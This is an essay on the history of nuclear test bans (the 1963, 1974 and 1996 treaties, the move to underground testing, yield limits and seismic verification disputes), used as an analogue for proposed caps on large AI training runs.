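# Nuclear test bans and simulation-based weapons design as an analogue for capping large AI experiments

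## What were nuclear tests for, and why compare them with large AI training runs?

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device for a purpose other than attack, usually to learn whether a design works and how well. The United States carried out the first one in New Mexico in July 1945, and seven other countries followed. Between 1963 and 1996, the nuclear powers gave up open-air tests, then the largest underground tests, then all tests. Their weapons laboratories stayed open throughout and continued their work with smaller experiments, old test data and supercomputers.

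Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now want a comparable limit on the largest computations that produce AI models. The test bans are a natural precedent for studying what such a limit would do, because governments ended the biggest experiments in a well-funded technical field but let most of its other work continue.

Limits on nuclear testing developed through three treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount; a kiloton is 1,000 tons.) The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban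 Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but is still not in force. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

### What a test measured

A full-scale test explodes a complete nuclear device to see whether and how well it works. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) puts a typical modern US weapon at about 6,000 components, and engineers can test nearly all of them, from batteries to firing circuits, without a nuclear explosion. The exception is the weapon's nuclear core. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a first stage driven by nuclear fission (the "primary") sets off a second stage that adds fusion (the "secondary"). Only a nuclear explosion runs that whole sequence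 under real conditions.

At the Nevada site where the United States did most of its testing, crews lowered the device and a rack of instruments down a deep hole, and hundreds of cables carried the readings to trailers on the surface. Mary Hockaday, a physicist who ran such instruments for Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Gibson (2025), in *Clouds and craters*, that months of work went into a nanosecond of data, and called a test "the ultimate final exam". Physicists at Los Alamos still check whether their computer codes can reproduce the recorded results of old explosions.

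Some nuclear tests had purposes other than checking whether a weapon worked. In *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, the physicist Richard Garwin (1997) listed twelve purposes that nuclear explosions had served, counting the two bombings of Japan as one. Several others were part of developing and producing weapons: developing a new model, proving that a novel idea works at all, and checking that production units perform like the prototypes. Some tests checked whether a weapon would still work in marginal conditions, such as extreme cold. Others were safety tests, which checked that a weapon would produce almost no nuclear yield if a bullet or fragment set off its chemical explosive at a single point.

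Other explosions used a bomb as a tool. The armed forces wanted to know what blast and radiation do to ships, missiles and electronics. Engineers hoped to dig with nuclear explosives, and one blast in Nevada in 1962 moved 12 million tons of earth. Physicists used explosions to reach pressures and temperatures that chemical explosives cannot produce, both for weapon design and to study questions with no military purpose, such as whether hydrogen can become a metal.

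The list does not include making a first, simple bomb. The uranium bomb design used on Hiroshima had never been tested in a nuclear explosion. In *A step toward what?* (2016), Zia Mian argues from this that testing mainly served to make weapons smaller and lighter, get them into service sooner, and develop thermonuclear weapons, for which he considers testing critical.

### How many tests, and how many for each weapon

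*The Nuclear Testing Tally*, published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, lists 2,056 tests by eight countries between 1945 and 2017. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted about 85 per cent of them. The busiest year was 1962, with 178 tests, or nearly one every two days.

For the United States the official count is 1,054 tests, 28 of them joint tests with Britain, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015). Sixty-three of these consisted of more than one explosion at practically the same moment, so the number of detonations is higher, at 1,149. The department sorts the detonations, and not the tests, by main purpose:

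| Main purpose | US detonations |
|---|---|
| Weapons related (data on nuclear devices) | 890 |
| Weapon effects | 100 |
| Safety experiments | 88 |
| Peaceful uses, such as excavation | 36 |
| Joint tests with Britain | 28 |
| Research on detecting underground tests | 7 |
| **Total** | **1,149** |

A little over three quarters of US nuclear detonations were mainly for weapon design and development. The figure of 890 often appears in writing on the subject, sometimes as 890 out of 1,026 tests, as in Mian's article, but that fraction mixes a count of detonations with a count of tests.

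Garwin says each new US weapon model took about six nuclear test explosions, and he reports a figure of some 22 for France. He doesn't explain the gap, and the French figure is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. Still, a difference of more than three to one suggests that the number of full-scale tests a design "needs" depends on the designers' experience, what other tools they have, and how much assurance they want before they stop testing.

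The figure of six tests per model also understates how much testing went into exploration. The National Academy of Sciences found that most US tests were for new designs, but only a small fraction of the warhead designs tested were identical to those that entered service. Much of the programme tested designs that the military never adopted.

Few tests, by contrast, were routine checks on finished weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Introduction to U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2021) refers to only "a handful" of tests that validated the reliability of weapons in the stockpile. In the last decade of testing, the United States exploded one stockpile weapon a year in what were called "stockpile confidence tests", but nearly all of these weapons were newly built, and the National Academy considers "production verification" a better name. The United States never tested any weapon often enough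 to work out its failure rate. For that kind of assurance, the laboratories relied on taking weapons apart and inspecting them.

Because nuclear tests were mainly a way to develop new designs, a test ban can be expected to hinder development much more than the upkeep of old weapons.

### Training runs and compute caps

The AI models at issue consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

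For language models, a common rule of thumb puts the size of a run at six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need ten years to do this, and a thousand such chips would need less than four days. Training runs for today's leading models are far larger.

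A compute cap legally limits the FLOP used in one training run or the hardware an actor may use. For example, *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let the same amount of computation produce a more capable model. If, for illustration, better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, a laboratory held to a cap of C could after t years train a model that would have taken C × 2ᵗ at the start. After five years, that is 32 times the cap. Under these assumptions, the cap would delay each level of capability but not prevent it.

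If researchers can find and check better methods in small runs, a cap doesn't slow their discovery. But if some methods show their advantage only in very large runs, the cap slows discovery as well, and the factor of two in the example shrinks. Weapon designers faced the same problem when they could no longer test large explosions. The question was how much of their knowledge had come from those tests, and how much they could learn some other way.

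An obvious weakness of the parallel is that a nuclear test destroys the device and leaves data, while a training run produces a working model that its owner can use the next day. A compute cap therefore prevents developers from getting a product as well as from running an experiment.

### Four things a ban might do

The question is whether forbidding the largest experiments stops technical progress, slows it, or moves it elsewhere. Specialists disagree even about warheads. Campaign groups argued in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) that a test ban directly constrains the development of new or more advanced weapons. Mian thinks the CTBT might not constrain any state significantly, and points to the plans of five nuclear-armed states to keep developing weapons without tests. Neither case is complete, because the campaign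 groups assert the constraint more than they demonstrate it, and much of Mian's evidence concerns what governments and laboratories expect to be able to do. Part of the disagreement is over the word "progress", which can mean a wholly new kind of weapon or a modest change to a proven one. It helps to separate four possible effects of a ban.

Progress might stop. The evidence would be that the measures designers care about stopped improving while the field still had money and a customer. For warheads, those measures included yield and yield for a given weight. For AI, the best model trained under the cap would be no more capable in the fifth year than in the first. Garwin expected progress to stop completely only for radically new concepts, such as a laser weapon powered by a nuclear explosion.

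A test ban might only slow weapons design, so that new designs still arrive, but later, at greater cost, or with less assurance that they work. The loss of assurance is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in a list of new weapons. Garwin thought a state could design and even build new warheads close to those it already knew, but would not fully trust them. Showing that a ban slowed design therefore requires comparing the time and money needed to take a weapon from first concept to service before and after the ban, as well as how confident the designers were. The AI counterpart is the rate of algorithmic progress before and after the cap, measured on the same tasks.

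Displacement, the movement of research from a forbidden kind of experiment to permitted ones that serve the same end, is harder to prove than people tend to assume. Researchers can easily document that money and staff went into substitutes, such as hydrodynamic tests, which drive a mock-up with ordinary explosives, and subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but allow no self-sustaining chain reaction. But a laboratory can spend a great deal on these and learn little. Stronger evidence would be a new warhead, or a more capable AI model, that its makers trust and that they developed without new experiments above the limit. There are hints of this at Los Alamos. The physicist Jessica Thrussell told Gibson that when her code models an old underground test well, she has more confidence in its predictions for new designs. That confidence still draws on data from explosive tests, which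 ended in 1992.

Finally, researchers might turn to different goals. The National Academy of Sciences said the US programme had changed fundamentally, from developing new designs to maintaining the existing stockpile. Such a change shows in the work the customer orders and in what the laboratory counts as success. An observer who counted only new designs would wrongly conclude that research had stopped. AI companies under a cap might likewise stop pursuing general capability and build cheap or specialised models instead.

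These effects can occur together, and a ban is seldom the only thing that changed. According to the National Academy, US warhead technology had already reached a plateau in the 1970s and early 1980s because the designs the military wanted were nearing physical limits. Testing was also declining. The U.S. Department of Energy lists 98 US tests for 1962, including joint tests, and six for 1992. The National Academy adds that stopping was easier because the military had no requirement for new designs that would need testing. Governments may give up an experiment once they have gained most of its benefits, in which case a lull in new warheads after 1992 would be weak evidence of the ban's effect.

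Comparing countries and comparing kinds of weapons work can both help show whether a test ban held designers back. The nuclear powers stopped testing at different times, the Soviet Union in 1990 and France and China in 1996, so their programmes may not have changed at the same time. Some kinds of weapons work also depended on test explosions far more than others, and if a ban held designers back, that work should have suffered most.

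## Did the 1963 ban on open-air tests slow weapons development?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended open-air testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but the American test programme grew. In the five full years after the treaty took effect, the United States carried out about 46 tests a year, more than twice its average for the 1950s. Designers moved most of their open-air work underground, using smaller explosions.

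### Fallout and the moratorium of 1958–61

Opposition to testing grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that settles out of an explosion's cloud. In early 1954 the United States set off the Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 8 megatons (million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15. A military analysis included in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003), put the dangerously contaminated area at about 5,000 square miles. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American weapons development, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

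At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, having just finished a large test series. President Eisenhower's science advisers thought a halt would suit the United States too. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year American weapons should be ahead in nearly every weight class, though the smaller and lighter ones could still improve. That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring stations could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all carried out some last tests, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

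For almost three years the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held no full-scale tests, although American laboratories ran some very small nuclear experiments. The moratorium was a loose one. Eisenhower let his pledge lapse at the end of 1959 and promised only to give notice before resuming. The Soviet pledge held only as long as the West did not test, and France exploded its first device in February 1960.

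On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began almost at once. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history written in the 1980s, counts 30 Soviet open-air tests within 60 days. A laboratory cannot prepare that many tests at such short notice, so the Soviet Union must have started preparing while the halt was still in effect. The United States resumed testing within two weeks, but only with small underground explosions. It was not ready to begin a full open-air series in the Pacific until the spring of 1962.

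### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Monitors can detect an open-air explosion from debris that drifts across borders. An underground explosion produces a tremor, which they have to distinguish from an earthquake. Soon after the Geneva meeting, American officials said that new data from underground tests suggested that this was much harder than the experts had thought. American scientists also calculated that setting off the device in a huge cavern could reduce the tremor by a factor of 100 or more.

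The new data led the United States to want more inspections on Soviet soil, because every tremor that might have been a nuclear test was a reason to send inspectors. Part of that increase was based on an error. According to Burr and Montford, the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figure, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the mistake.

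By 1963 President Kennedy had lowered his demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but the National Academies say neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. The two sides also had not agreed on how an inspection would work, or on how many automatic seismic stations each would accept. Khrushchev saw the inspectors as spies, and he later wrote that they would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was.

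John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a treaty that exempted underground tests in January 1959, and Eisenhower proposed a version that April. The United States and Britain offered it again in the summer of 1962, but the Soviet delegation turned it down because it would let testing continue. The American and Soviet governments therefore both knew that the treaty would allow further testing when Khrushchev reversed his position on 2 July 1963. The American military much preferred this treaty to a complete ban, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a continuing underground programme one of their conditions for supporting it. There is less evidence about what Soviet weapon designers expected, but their government accepted a text with no limit on the number or size of underground tests.

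After years of deadlock, the final negotiation took ten days. The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force on 10 October. The treaty allows an underground explosion as long as it causes no radioactive debris outside the territory of the country that carries it out. It has no inspections, because each side trusted its own instruments to detect a violation. It has no end date, but a party may withdraw. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, counts 125 parties today.

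### Tests, yields and fallout before and after

In the table below, the test counts come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), which reproduces and updates a table by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and counts joint US-British tests as British. The estimates of total American yield for each year come from Norris and Cochran's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (1994). The last column gives the fission debris that all countries together put into the atmosphere, expressed as the energy of the fission that produced it. Those figures come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation.

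| Year | US tests, open air | US tests, underground | Soviet tests, open air | Soviet tests, underground | US yield (megatons) | Fission debris, all countries (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0.35 | 5.1 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 35.6 | 20.6 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 0.06 | 18.3 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
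| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 1969 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 19 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

(The open-air columns include a few underwater tests.)

The two superpowers had stopped open-air testing before the treaty. The last proper American open-air explosion took place on 4 November 1962, and the four in the table for 1963 appear to be experiments on how nuclear material would scatter in a storage or transport accident. The treaty made this lull permanent. It is impossible to know how long the lull would have lasted otherwise, but the previous halt had ended in the most intense burst of testing ever.

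The 1962 peak is also a poor baseline for measuring the ban's effect. Norris and Cochran attribute the record number of American tests that year to the expectation that open-air testing would soon end. The 1950s are a fairer comparison. The United States averaged 19 tests a year in that decade and 46 a year in 1964–68. The Soviet Union averaged 13 a year from 1953 to 1958, 15 a year in 1964–68, and more than 21 a year over the following decade.

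Soviet testing did drop, to none in 1963 and only nine in 1964. The Soviet Union had carried out two underground tests by the time it signed the treaty, compared with more than a hundred by the United States, so Soviet laboratories may have needed time to learn the technique. But they had also just finished 138 tests in two years and may have had plenty of data to work through.

Yields fell much more than the number of tests did. In the ten years from 1964 to 1973, all American tests together released about 22 megatons, less than the tests of 1962 alone. The average American test shrank from nearly 680 kilotons in 1952–58 to under 60 kilotons in 1964–73. These figures are rough because the US government published only a range for most explosions, and Norris and Cochran had to assume a typical value within each range. But the worldwide totals show a similar difference. The UN committee estimates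 that 543 open-air explosions released 440 megatons and 1,876 underground ones released 90, which works out to about 810 kilotons each in the air and 48 underground.

The treaty clearly worked as a public health measure, although fallout declined more slowly than testing because debris from the 1961 and 1962 tests had risen into the stratosphere and took years to come down. The world average radiation dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963. The amount of radioactive strontium settling on the northern hemisphere fell by 94 per cent between 1963 and 1967. Still, 32 underground explosions at the Nevada site leaked enough radioactive material to contaminate land outside it.

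### What it took to move underground

The United States had fired its first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in September 1957, so it already knew how to test underground by 1963. But it needed more room for higher-yield tests. Within a month of the treaty's entry into force, the Atomic Energy Commission had an agreement with the Air Force to use Pahute Mesa, a large area next to its existing Nevada test site. The commission conducted its largest underground explosion on Amchitka, an island in Alaska.

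The extra cost of testing underground is hard to establish. Burr and Montford say underground tests were more expensive but give no figures. The prices Norris and Cochran list, from about $3 million to $75 million, are for tests in tunnels from 1982 onwards. Most of these were elaborate experiments on military equipment rather than ordinary design tests, so they are a poor guide to what a laboratory paid in 1964.

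Open-air testing was also expensive. The Pacific series needed ships, aircraft and island bases, and the United States opened the Nevada site in 1951 partly to avoid that expense. Moving from Pacific atolls to underground testing in Nevada may even have saved it money on some tests. There is no sign in the test counts that cost was holding the programme back.

Designers also learned to study underground some of what they had studied in the open. Their main method for studying weapon effects was to dig a tunnel that gave radiation a straight path, hundreds of feet long, from the nuclear device to the equipment under test. In a 1982 test called Huron Landing, engineers used 3,000 data channels to run some 400 experiments on parts of the MX missile. A 1985 test exposed satellite electronics in the same way. To study blast and cratering, crews set off a very small device inside a hemispherical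 cavern 22 metres across and measured how the shock travelled through the air and the ground. These examples date from two decades after the treaty, so they don't show how quickly designers developed these methods.

### What designers built, and what they could no longer test

Bethe told the acting secretary of state in 1958 that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". The most obvious improvement left was to make warheads smaller and lighter, and designers could test small warheads underground at full power.

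The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 with three warheads of a new type, the W62, each of which could strike a separate target. The Poseidon submarine missile followed in 1971 and typically carried ten new W68 warheads. Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads entered service in the mid-1970s. Putting many warheads on one missile was probably the most important change in nuclear forces in the decade after the treaty, and it depended on compact, sturdy warheads. This is a clear case of displacement, because laboratories moved their experiments underground, where testing was still legal, and the armed forces trusted the resulting weapons enough to deploy them by the thousand.

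For a time, countries could still test even multi-megaton warheads underground. In November 1971, the United States tested the warhead for Spartan, a missile meant to intercept incoming warheads in space, at Amchitka. The UN radiation committee lists that explosion at just under five megatons. A Soviet underground test in 1973 was also in the megaton range.

The treaty mainly limited what weapons designers could learn about nuclear explosions at high altitude. In July 1962 an American test called Starfish, with a yield of more than a megaton, exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific and damaged satellites at great distances, which nobody had predicted. The United States carried out a few more high-altitude tests that autumn, but the treaty ruled out any after that. This mattered most for missile defence, because nuclear explosions set off by either side might blind the radars and break the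 communications on which the defence relied. Tunnel tests could show whether a circuit survived a burst of radiation, but could not reproduce what happens to the upper atmosphere over hundreds of kilometres. The Spartan designers could therefore confirm that the warhead worked, but nobody could test the whole system in the conditions it would face. The National Academies report that supporters and opponents of a complete test ban agreed in the 1980s on how severe this limit was, and disagreed only on whether it was a bad thing, since many supporters thought that missile defences would fuel the arms race.

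Missile silos posed a similar problem. Measuring exactly how much blast a silo can withstand would take a large nuclear explosion at or near the surface, which the treaty banned. Engineers used large charges of ordinary explosive instead. Supporters of a complete ban thought this was good enough, and added that missiles were becoming so accurate that no silo would survive anyway.

The treaty also ruled out testing the very largest weapons. The biggest Soviet test of 1961 released 50 megatons by the Soviet figure and 57 by an American estimate, and American analysts believed it was a reduced-yield version of a 100-megaton bomb. No country has tested anything near that size since. This probably did not hold back any weapon the armed forces wanted, because a more accurate missile needs less yield to destroy the same target.

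The rule on debris was also a problem for engineers who hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, because a blast that throws out earth also releases radioactivity. The United States carried out four more excavation tests between 1965 and 1968.

The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that keeping America's lead required testing "in all environments". They were right that only open-air tests could answer some questions, but those questions were far more about the effects of weapons than their design. New warheads may still have taken somewhat longer or cost somewhat more to develop than they would have without the treaty. Neither Burr and Montford nor the National Academies compare development times before and after 1963, and a modest delay would not show up in a count of tests or a list of new missiles.

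### The two countries that stayed out

France and China refused to sign, and both saw the treaty as hypocrisy by powers that had already done their own open-air tests. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb less than three years later. By 1980 it had carried out 23 open-air tests, with a combined yield of 21.9 megatons according to the Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*.

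France is the more interesting comparison because it moved in the opposite direction from the superpowers, from underground to open-air testing. It carried out 13 underground tests in the Algerian desert between 1961 and 1966, then tested in the air in French Polynesia for the next eight years, mostly with devices hung from balloons. It developed its hydrogen bomb during those eight years and returned to underground testing in 1975.

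This choice suggests that open-air testing was easier, at least for a country that was setting up a new site and working towards larger yields. The evidence is imperfect because Algeria had become independent in 1962, and France had to leave its desert site whichever method it preferred. But France already knew how to test underground and was free to choose, and it still returned to open-air testing despite years of protest. The treaty would therefore have been a real burden for a programme at that stage.

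Tests by France and China undid only part of the ban's health benefit. Between 1964 and 1980, they put debris from about 18 megatons of fission into the atmosphere, a quarter of what the superpowers had released in 1962 alone.

### A health measure or a brake on the arms race?

The usual view is that the treaty made testing cleaner but did little else. The Nuclear Museum's history of the treaty quotes the US State Department's view that it "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". An encyclopedia article, *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, reaches much the same conclusion. For the United States, the test counts and the new warheads of the 1970s support this view. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the Soviet Union, which tested little in 1963 and 1964, but its programme soon recovered.

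Burr and Montford go further and argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The political history supports their argument. Fallout had drawn the public into the debate, and once the superpowers moved their tests underground, the pressure for a complete ban faded. The National Academies note that governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years.

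The treaty's effect on weapons development therefore depends largely on what would have happened without it. If the alternative was unlimited open-air testing, the treaty was a mild hindrance. But if public anger over fallout would eventually have forced a complete ban, the treaty let the laboratories keep testing for decades longer. The second possibility is speculative, since the dispute over inspections had blocked a complete ban even when public anger was at its height.

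The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum also quotes, agrees that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers. But he believes it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive. Slowing the spread was one of the treaty's purposes. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by the end of 1974 only six countries had tested one.

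That is weak support for Rhodes, however. Kennedy's figure was a fear rather than a careful forecast, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could also have limited the spread of weapons in the same years. France and China, which were building up their arsenals fastest outside the superpowers' control, did not sign the 1963 ban. India did sign it, and exploded its first device underground in 1974, as the ban allowed. Some of Kennedy's advisers had foreseen that a newcomer could develop a weapon entirely through underground tests, but they thought the ban was worth trying anyway. The higher price of a test may well have discouraged or delayed some governments, but to show that it did, Rhodes would need evidence of a government that wanted to test and held back because of the cost.

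## What could designers still do when tests were limited by size?

The 1963 treaty restricted where countries could test, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit is the closest nuclear equivalent of a compute cap. Governments later debated much lower limits, down to a few pounds of explosive, and American laboratories had already worked under a limit of that kind during the moratorium of 1958–61.

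### Why 150 kilotons?

In March 1974, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in principle to ban explosions above some yield but did not decide which, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974*, recalls that the two delegations had to leave the limit blank when they wrote the treaty. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were to fill it in at their Moscow summit that summer.

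In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe how the proposed limit on test size rose from 75 to 150 kilotons. The head of the US arms control agency recommended the lower figure, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, so verification doesn't explain the choice. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 probably won because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site for its biggest explosions, while large tests in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas and testing in Alaska was politically awkward.

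The two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches of the limit a year, because designers cannot predict the yield of an experimental device exactly. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for purposes such as excavation, so that neither side could disguise a large weapon test as engineering.

The 150-kiloton limit took effect only in the spring of 1976, almost two years after the signing, to give negotiators time to finish the companion treaty. In the meantime, the United States tested prototypes of new warheads and bombs at two to seven times the yield it would permit. AI developers who knew that a compute cap was coming would have the same reason to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

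### New weapons above the limit

Several American weapons with yields well above 150 kilotons entered service after the limit took effect. The B83 bomb, which has a maximum yield of 1.2 megatons according to Wikipedia's *B83 nuclear bomb*, arrived in 1983. The W88 warhead for the Trident II submarine missile followed in 1989. The MX, a land-based missile of the 1980s, also carried a new high-yield warhead. A Pentagon official testified in 1987 that most warheads on Soviet long-range land-based missiles had yields of around 500 kilotons.

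The director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, told the Senate in 1987 that high-yield tests just before the limit took effect had provided enough data to certify the yields of the MX and Trident II warheads and the B83. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. The American weapons therefore do not prove that designers could develop large warheads from small tests alone.

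The designers still had to complete the weapons without another full-yield test, which took 7 years for the B83 and 13 for the W88. In general terms, a test below 150 kilotons could run a weapon's primary at full power and show that the secondary ignited. Designers could then calculate the full yield with computer codes they had checked against the earlier large explosions. Van der Vink and Paine say that methods for this extrapolation improved after 1976. They add that missiles became more accurate, so the armed forces had less need for high yields.

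The Livermore director's account calls for some caution. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) points out that the weapons laboratories backed the Reagan administration's rejection of a complete ban, so their directors had a reason to stress the need for tests. But his dates fit the history of the W88, because Los Alamos did much of the work on it before 1976.

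The limit did not reduce the number of tests. Between the spring of 1976 and the treaty's ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 and the Soviet Union about 278. The Office of Technology Assessment (1988), an agency that advised Congress on technical questions, concluded that test limits had not restricted the development of new types of warheads and bombs. That is true of the weapons that entered service, but designers had already thought of the B83, MX and Trident II weapons by 1976. A high-yield warhead first thought of after that would be much better evidence of what designers could do by extrapolation alone.

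### Estimating yield from a tremor

A limit on yield is only useful if each side can measure the other's explosions. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, both sides planned to do this mainly with seismometers.

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The first to arrive at a distant station is the P wave, which compresses and stretches the rock as it passes. Seismologists measure its height and period on the recordings, correct for distance, and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude, M. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, Y, with a formula of this form:

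M = A + B log Y + bias correction

The constants A and B come from explosions of known yield, which for the United States meant its own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. The bias correction allows for the rock under a particular test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, but the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than an identical one in Nevada. American scientists had known this since the 1960s. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device that the United States exploded in Alaska in 1965.

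Even a small error in the bias correction causes a large error in the estimated yield, because the scale is logarithmic. The American values of A and B are secret, but suppose that B is 0.75 and the right correction is 0.35, a figure that the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used. Without any correction, an analyst would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three. With half the correction, a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 257 kilotons.

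Estimates also scatter at random. In the 1980s, American officials described their method as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95 out of 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half would fall between 118 and 190. Seismologists can reduce the scatter by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so two methods reduce a factor of 2 to 1.6, and three reduce it to 1.5.

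Averaging cannot, however, fix a wrong bias correction. For that, seismologists need to calibrate the site by recording an explosion there whose yield they know from another method. The 1974 treaty called for an exchange of such data, which might have reassured senators who were reluctant to approve the treaty because they doubted the yield estimates. But the exchange would happen only after both countries had ratified the treaty.

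### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

As soon as the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government firmly rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that its yield estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. Legal tests near the limit were therefore likely to look like violations. Throughout the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

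Officials also misrepresented the random error. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, which made it sound as if the Soviet Union could safely test at twice the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. For three such explosions, the chance was about one in 64,000. A government that wanted to cheat could not predict the random error, which might just as easily make a 300-kiloton test look like 600. It could exploit only a systematic error, and only if it knew the United States was underestimating its tests.

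Those who believed that the Soviet Union was cheating had one real piece of evidence, which was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became noticeably bigger in the late 1970s. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from a conservative think tank, argued that Soviet yields nearly doubled within a year of the change in the American method. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions other possible explanations, such as Soviet laboratories moving their larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. It also notes that the same pattern had appeared at the Kazakhstan site in the two years before the treaty.

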